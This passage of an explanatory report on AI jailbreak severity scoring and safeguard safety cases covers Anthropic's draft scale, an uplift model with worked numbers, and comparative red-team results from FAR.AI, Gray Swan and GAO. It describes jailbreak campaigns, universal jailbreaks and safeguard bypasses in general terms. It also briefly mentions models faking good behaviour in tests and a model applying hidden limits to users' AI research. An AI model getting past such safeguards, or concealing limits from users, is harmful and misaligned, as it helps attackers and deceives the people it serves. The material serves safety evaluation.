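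To show how the scale works, Anthropic returns to Log4Shell, its example of a flaw that was once new and is now easy to find. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, the capability gain would have been above zero, so graders would have gone on to the other three factors. A technique that worked only on this flaw would have scored zero for breadth, lowering the total. But graders could have raised the level, because a new critical flaw in such common software can justify an urgent response by itself.

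If a model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing as before and the filter misses it as before, so the score has changed only because other tools have improved.

Amazon's finding would also have been rated CJS-0 if graders had accepted Anthropic's comparison with other models. The government could have replied that nobody had measured the capability gain properly, because the researchers had tried the technique only on easy flaws. With the scale, both sides could at least have seen that they needed to test the technique on harder flaws.

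### Who scores, and against what baseline

Anthropic's draft describes how to score a jailbreak but doesn't appoint an independent scorer. Developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks. Both have found serious jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want an independent expert to hear appeals and, eventually, an outside organisation to do the grading.

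They take the CERT Coordination Center as their model, which has collected reports of software flaws since 1988 and arranged fixes with the companies affected. They think Anthropic's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is better than most. It doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can also report it to other affected companies. Anthropic's programme for CBRN jailbreaks is much more restrictive.

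CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency grade jailbreaks. Its scale also has four factors, including depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for an agent on a long task. Government graders would have no product to protect, but they might not be neutral. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that this was related to the export controls, but a company in Anthropic's position would probably also want the right to appeal.

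The choice of baseline may matter more than the choice of grader. Anthropic counts other AI models among the tools attackers already have, so each capable model with weak safeguards makes jailbreaks of the next one look less serious. A series of releases could greatly increase the danger while each new jailbreak scored zero. OpenAI avoids this for biological weapons by using a fixed baseline of 2021 tools, but a fixed baseline would suit Log4Shell badly, because any scanner can now find it. A developer could report comparisons with both today's tools and those of a fixed date. Readers could then see how much attackers gain from this particular jailbreak and how much they gain from the industry's overall progress.

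People could also disagree about which models belong in the baseline. Anthropic said that rival models could find, without a jailbreak, the flaws it had reviewed, which makes the comparison fair. If those models had needed the same jailbreak, attackers would still have had other ways to get the answer, but the technique would have been a problem for the whole industry.

The scoring system in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats such a case very differently. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, and 40% of the score depends on how many developers and models the technique affects. A jailbreak that worked on every model tested would get 4 points for that alone. On Anthropic's scale, the same fact could reduce the capability gain to zero and end the scoring. A company deciding what to fix first and an agency watching the whole industry might reasonably want different scores, but they shouldn't mistake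 one for the other.

Many minor jailbreaks may also add up. Suppose an attacker has five techniques, each of which works on one type of flaw. Each scores low for breadth, but together they cover as much as one broad technique that would score high. Graders may raise the level for such combinations, but only if somebody has all five reports and notices the connection. Probably nobody would if the techniques came from five different bounty programmes with non-disclosure agreements.

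Jailbreaks with no capability gain are a partial exception. If other models can already do every step of an attack, the attacker doesn't need Fable. But a strong agent may be able to connect the steps without help when weaker models can't, so graders should test the whole sequence as well as the parts. Anthropic's draft also leaves unclear whether graders could raise a jailbreak's level after scoring had stopped at zero.

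Resilient Cyber argues that Anthropic's proposed scale could share a weakness of CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled it. CVSS measures a flaw's severity but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected system is exposed, and US agencies recently stopped using it to set deadlines for repairs. Likewise, a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot could get the same score as a jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. The article also objects to companies running a scale that grades their own models, and would prefer an industry body such as OWASP to run it. That objection is sound, although the article's author helped found OWASP's competing scale.

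Anthropic still described CJS as an early draft in late November 2026. It doesn't seem to have published a revised version, and no other developer or government agency appears to have adopted the scale.

### Limits that users couldn't see

Before the suspension, hidden limits on Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI had caused a dispute. Anthropic had disclosed them in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, which acknowledged that the intervention was "not visible to the user".

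Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms of use. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the backlash began within hours of the release, and by the next day Anthropic had decided to make the limits visible.

Some critics objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Others objected to the rule itself, including Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. He complained that Anthropic was free to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Making the limits visible addressed the secrecy but not the objection to the threat model, in which Anthropic had treated other people's AI research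 as a harm to prevent.

The small share of affected traffic was not very reassuring, because users couldn't tell which answers were affected. An AI researcher who got a poor answer couldn't know whether the problem was too hard for Fable or the filter had been triggered. They also couldn't report a false positive that looked like an ordinary mistake, so Anthropic would have lost much of the feedback it needed to judge whether its rule was too broad.

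## How can anyone tell whether the combination is strong enough?

A severity scale grades one jailbreak at a time. To decide whether to release a model, a developer also has to estimate how much harm people will do with it despite all its safeguards. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues set out a way to calculate this. In their example, a hypothetical developer measures how long the safeguards delay an attacker, estimates how many attackers would give up because of the delay, and compares the remaining harm with a limit set in advance.

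### Measuring the delay

The developer first asks experts to write harmful requests representative of those an attacker on the chosen pathway would need to make. If the pathway has too many variations to cover, the experts can pick requests that are unusually easy to get past the safeguards, such as malware tasks that closely resemble ordinary programming. An attacker who fails with these requests will probably fail with the rest.

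A red team then tries to get the protected model to fulfil these requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The developer records how long each red teamer takes to get each additional answer, combines the results and extrapolates the trend to longer projects.

Account bans would disrupt this measurement, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells red teamers when they would have lost one, and adds a time penalty. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by finding out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes three days and a red teamer would have lost five accounts, the developer adds 15 days. Red teamers can't break the law, so experts estimate how much faster a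 criminal could open a new account.

### Turning the delay into expected harm

The core calculation is a multiplication:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The probability of success depends on how long people are willing to keep trying, which varies from person to person. Clymer and colleagues therefore average over everyone who makes an attempt:

*P* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

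Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* will succeed, and *f*(*t*) describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The developer calculates the expected harm once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below the limit *T*. (The paper's printed equation for the world without the model contains the success probability for an unprotected model, evidently a slip.)

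The red team's results determine *p*(*t*) for the protected model. Suppose a project needs *r* answers and an attacker could get *Q* of them a day from an unprotected model. With safeguards, the attacker also spends a time *E*(*r*) getting past them:

*p*(protected) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unprotected) at time *r*/*Q*

With safeguards, the same answers give the same chance of success but take longer to get. A project that needs 180 answers, at one a day, takes six months with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards adds 300 days, it takes 16 months.

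Suppose also that the project would take 24 months without help from a model, that 1,000 people attempt it each year, and that each success causes $10 million in damage. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that everyone who persists long enough succeeds and nobody else does.

| Situation | Months needed | People who persist that long | Added successes | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 24 | 10 | – | – |
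| Unprotected model | 6 | 120 | 110 | $1.1 billion |
| Model with safeguards | 16 | 30 | 20 | $200 million |

The safeguards cut the added successes from 110 to 20 because 90 people give up between the sixth month and the sixteenth. They don't make the project impossible for anyone. A filter that a determined attacker can beat may therefore still prevent most of the harm, as long as beating it takes long enough.

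### When someone publishes a working jailbreak

Suppose the developer in this example set *T* at $500 million a year. The protected model adds $200 million in harm, so the developer releases it. Then someone posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy. This removes the 300 days of extra work, so the project takes six months again. If the jailbreak keeps working, 120 people a year will eventually succeed, and the added harm will reach $1.1 billion, the same as if the model had no safeguards.

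Reaching that level takes time, because attackers still have six months of work to do. In the first month, people near the end of their projects finish early, so seven or eight succeed instead of the usual two or three. Others get ahead by almost two months, so some who would have given up will now finish. If people give up at a steady rate and the developer fixes the problem after a month, the jailbreak causes about a dozen extra successes that year. The added harm is about $320 million, which is still below the limit.

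Clymer and colleagues propose a rule for when to act that allows for this lag. The developer releases a model only if its estimated risk is below *T*. After release, the red team keeps working and looks for jailbreaks on the internet and on black markets, as an attacker would. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed *T*, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Since the response may take the whole month, each evaluation has to predict risk a month ahead, allowing for the possibility that the safeguards suddenly stop working.

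The one-month figure is arbitrary, and each developer would have to justify it. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, which used invented numbers, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. They assumed that publishing the jailbreak wouldn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. They also acknowledge that a month is too slow if an attacker can cause large-scale harm within days, but they don't solve that problem.

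Most jailbreaks are less serious than the one in this example, so a developer needs a way to identify the urgent ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like Anthropic's draft scale. A jailbreak that scored high on all three would remove most of the delay in the calculation.

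### The claims in the safety case

The developer presents all of this as a safety case. Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds at most *T* to expected harm. That claim depends on several others.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds risk only by helping novices along the chosen pathway | Experts' assessment of capability tests | A second pathway, or experts who gain from the model too |
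| The developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing risk rise | Written policies | A flaw that retraining can't fix, and managers who won't restrict access |
| The evaluations don't underestimate risk, now or over the next month | A skilled red team, representative requests and cautious estimates | Attackers who are better than the red team |
| The risk forecast for the next month is below *T* | The uplift model | Wrong estimates of how many people will try or how long they will persist |
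| The safeguards will stay in place and keep working | The same policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Commercial pressure to relax a filter, or theft of the weights |

The developer also has to show that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues defended this partly by arguing that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer would need to recheck this for each new model.

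The safety case follows the five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), where three of the paper's authors worked. The first is to state what the safeguards must prevent, which threat modelling determines. The second is to describe the safeguards, including any runtime filters. The third and fourth correspond to the red-team evaluation, the uplift model and the policies for responding after release. The last is to argue from this evidence that the safeguards meet the requirement. Without the first step, a developer could still count the attacks its filter blocked but couldn't tell whether it had blocked enough.

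### A comparison of four companies

Each developer would make its own safety case, with its own requests and red team, so the results would be hard to compare. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested models from four companies with the same attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 attacks that randomly combined 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. An experienced red teamer put together another 500 attacks.

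The attacks covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one domain. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and dropped any that failed on more than half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
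|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

On the two weaker models, expertise raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from about 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from about 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more efficiently.

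FAR.AI used these attacks to define a Minimal Standard for safeguards. To meet it, a model must resist known or easily discovered attacks of these kinds, using defences that other developers have already described and deployed. Failing the standard is therefore strong evidence of a problem the developer could have avoided.

Passing is much weaker evidence of security, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 working jailbreaks could remain. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which got past Anthropic's filter in other tests.

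The dollar figures are best read as a ranking, because they assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. That omission matters less than it once did, because strong models lose little ability when jailbroken. The automated graders missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that human graders identified and wrongly counted 2% of failed attempts as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher.

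### Attackers can switch providers

Someone who can't get past Fable 5's safeguards can try Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore argues that public safety depends heavily on the weakest safeguards among the capable models attackers can reach.

Suppose a second company in the invented example offers an equally capable model with safeguards that take no time to get past. Attackers who switch can finish in six months, so up to 120 a year succeed instead of 30. The first company's calculation would miss this extra harm whichever baseline it used. If it compares its model with a world that has no models, it may still find only 20 added successes. If it counts the second model among attackers' existing tools, its own contribution falls to zero, just as a jailbreak's score can on Anthropic's scale.

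Switching models has some drawbacks for attackers. Every provider they try gets another chance to notice them, and the weaker model must be capable enough for the project. But the capability gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

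Refusal training in an open-weight model may do little to slow attackers. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) tested one of the strongest such models. The model gave harmful help for 0.3% of direct requests, but for up to 99.4% when the researchers used a single reusable technique. A developer with strong filters should therefore expect them to delay some cyberattacks only until a downloadable model can do the same work.

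### The latest public tests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for more recent ones. Its main figure for weapons safeguards is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the results for three models released in November 2026 were:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
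| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures are compatible with FAR.AI's finding that some models had no universal jailbreaks, because Gray Swan counts individual successes, while FAR.AI required one technique to work on most of a domain. Both measures are useful, but a threat model also has to specify how many attempts an attacker gets and how many answers the attacker needs. At a 1.4% success rate per attempt, someone with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time.

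Gray Swan also ran a public competition in November in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on various models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but all the successes came from 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter of the total, who averaged more than 130 each. A developer who used the 2.8% average to represent a skilled attacker would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, launched its Safety Index on December 1. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. The index therefore measures part of the burden on honest users, which FAR.AI's comparison doesn't.

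The harmful requests in the index are for things that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes scoring easier but leaves out the dual-use work that caused most of the trouble with Fable 5. The index also doesn't measure how long an attacker with uncommon techniques would need to jailbreak a model. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without any separate classifiers. This is a reasonable way to imitate an attacker, but readers can infer little from the results about an open-weight model inside a company's well-protected product.

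Average scores can hide the weaknesses that attackers look for. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 tasks covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. They reworded each task in several ways and placed it in a realistic scenario. When they counted only a model's worst result on each task, scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. An attacker can try several wordings and keep the one that works, so the worst result is more useful for threat modelling. In a small survey, 20 of 21 people said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent.

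Test results can also go out of date while the model keeps the same name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless to catastrophic. Most models changed little between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model suddenly began to answer about 57% of the harmless prompts, up from 37%. Biologists probably welcomed this change, but a model could just as suddenly begin to answer more harmful requests. Repeated tests would help a developer notice, which is why Clymer and colleagues want evaluations to continue after release.

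### What governments have tested

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, investigators used the platforms to create viable plans for two kinds of attack, one with a homemade bomb and one on the electrical grid. Gliha and Freeman (2026) note in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that the investigators got past the safeguards on all four platforms. This took less than 12 hours each time, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO's summary doesn't identify which platform produced which plan.

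The result is worrying because the investigators were using ordinary public services, with whatever protections the companies had. But it doesn't measure uplift, because GAO didn't compare the plans with those of similar people who had no AI model, and many of the facts in such a plan may be easy to find elsewhere. The tests also involved a different threat from the one most strict filters address. A homemade bomb requires far less expert help than a biological weapon, so an attacker might need only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues admit that their kind of safety case is hard to justify for such threats, since delaying each of a few requests adds little time overall.

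For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI researchers switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested them in Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models solved it. In the invented example, this kind of test would help estimate the six months that a project takes with an unprotected model, but it can't show whether safeguards would increase that to 16 months.

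### How much trust do the estimates deserve?

Many inputs to an uplift model are guesses. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a biological attack, or how many would still be trying after 16 months. In the invented example, if 70 people persisted that long instead of 30, the protected model would add $600 million in harm instead of $200 million, and the developer shouldn't release it. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest making cautious assumptions, but warn that too much caution could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

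The safeguards in the example remove 82% of the added successes (90 of 110), and that percentage stays the same whether 100 people make an attempt each year or 10,000, and however much damage each success does. A developer can therefore compare two filters without knowing the number of attempts or the damage per success. But it needs both to decide whether the harm is below *T*, and if the estimate is anywhere near that limit, nobody knows the answer. Even then, the calculation shows which guess matters most, so the developer knows what to study next. Without the calculation, the developer would still be relying on guesses about the same things, but critics couldn't see them.

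Another objection is that red teams aren't much like real attackers. They work for pay, obey the law and stop when the contract ends. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with proven skill at getting past safeguards, paying them large sums for success, and giving them at least as much information and money as a novice would have. Red teamers shouldn't own shares in the company, since they would then profit from finding nothing. The developer also shouldn't train the safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the same routine fixes it uses after release, because the filter might otherwise learn to stop only that team.

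These measures are a good answer if the attackers are novices, but they are less convincing once the model is public and thousands of people start looking for jailbreaks, any of whom may publish what they find. FAR.AI's results show how much a single expert can change the outcome. An estimate from a small red team before release is likely to be too optimistic, though a developer can keep testing after release and pay outsiders to report jailbreaks.

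The last objection, that developers assess their own safeguards, applies to every step of Clymer and colleagues' method. Outside testers can check some of the steps, and there is evidence that they find real problems. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions with different safeguards switched on. With all its safeguards, the model refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening. With the separate biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, so refusal training was adding almost nothing on this task. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

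A test of the complete system would have missed this weakness because the classifiers masked it. An attacker who got past them would have met almost no further resistance. This is a good reason to let outsiders test each layer separately, which they can do only if the developer cooperates.

Developers don't always cooperate with outside testers. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that in September, for the first time, Anthropic released a model without sending it to AISI. FAR.AI and Gray Swan can test any public model without permission, but they can't switch off its filters to test the underlying model.

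Outsiders can check a release decision only if developers publish their estimates about attackers as well as *T*. Clymer and colleagues put an interactive version of their uplift model online, and a company could do the same with the numbers behind a real release. It might have to withhold some details about weapons, but the expected number of attempts, the delay the red team measured and the limit on acceptable harm would be of little help to an attacker. A critic who thought that 70 people, rather than 30, would persist for 16 months could then check whether releasing the model still made sense.
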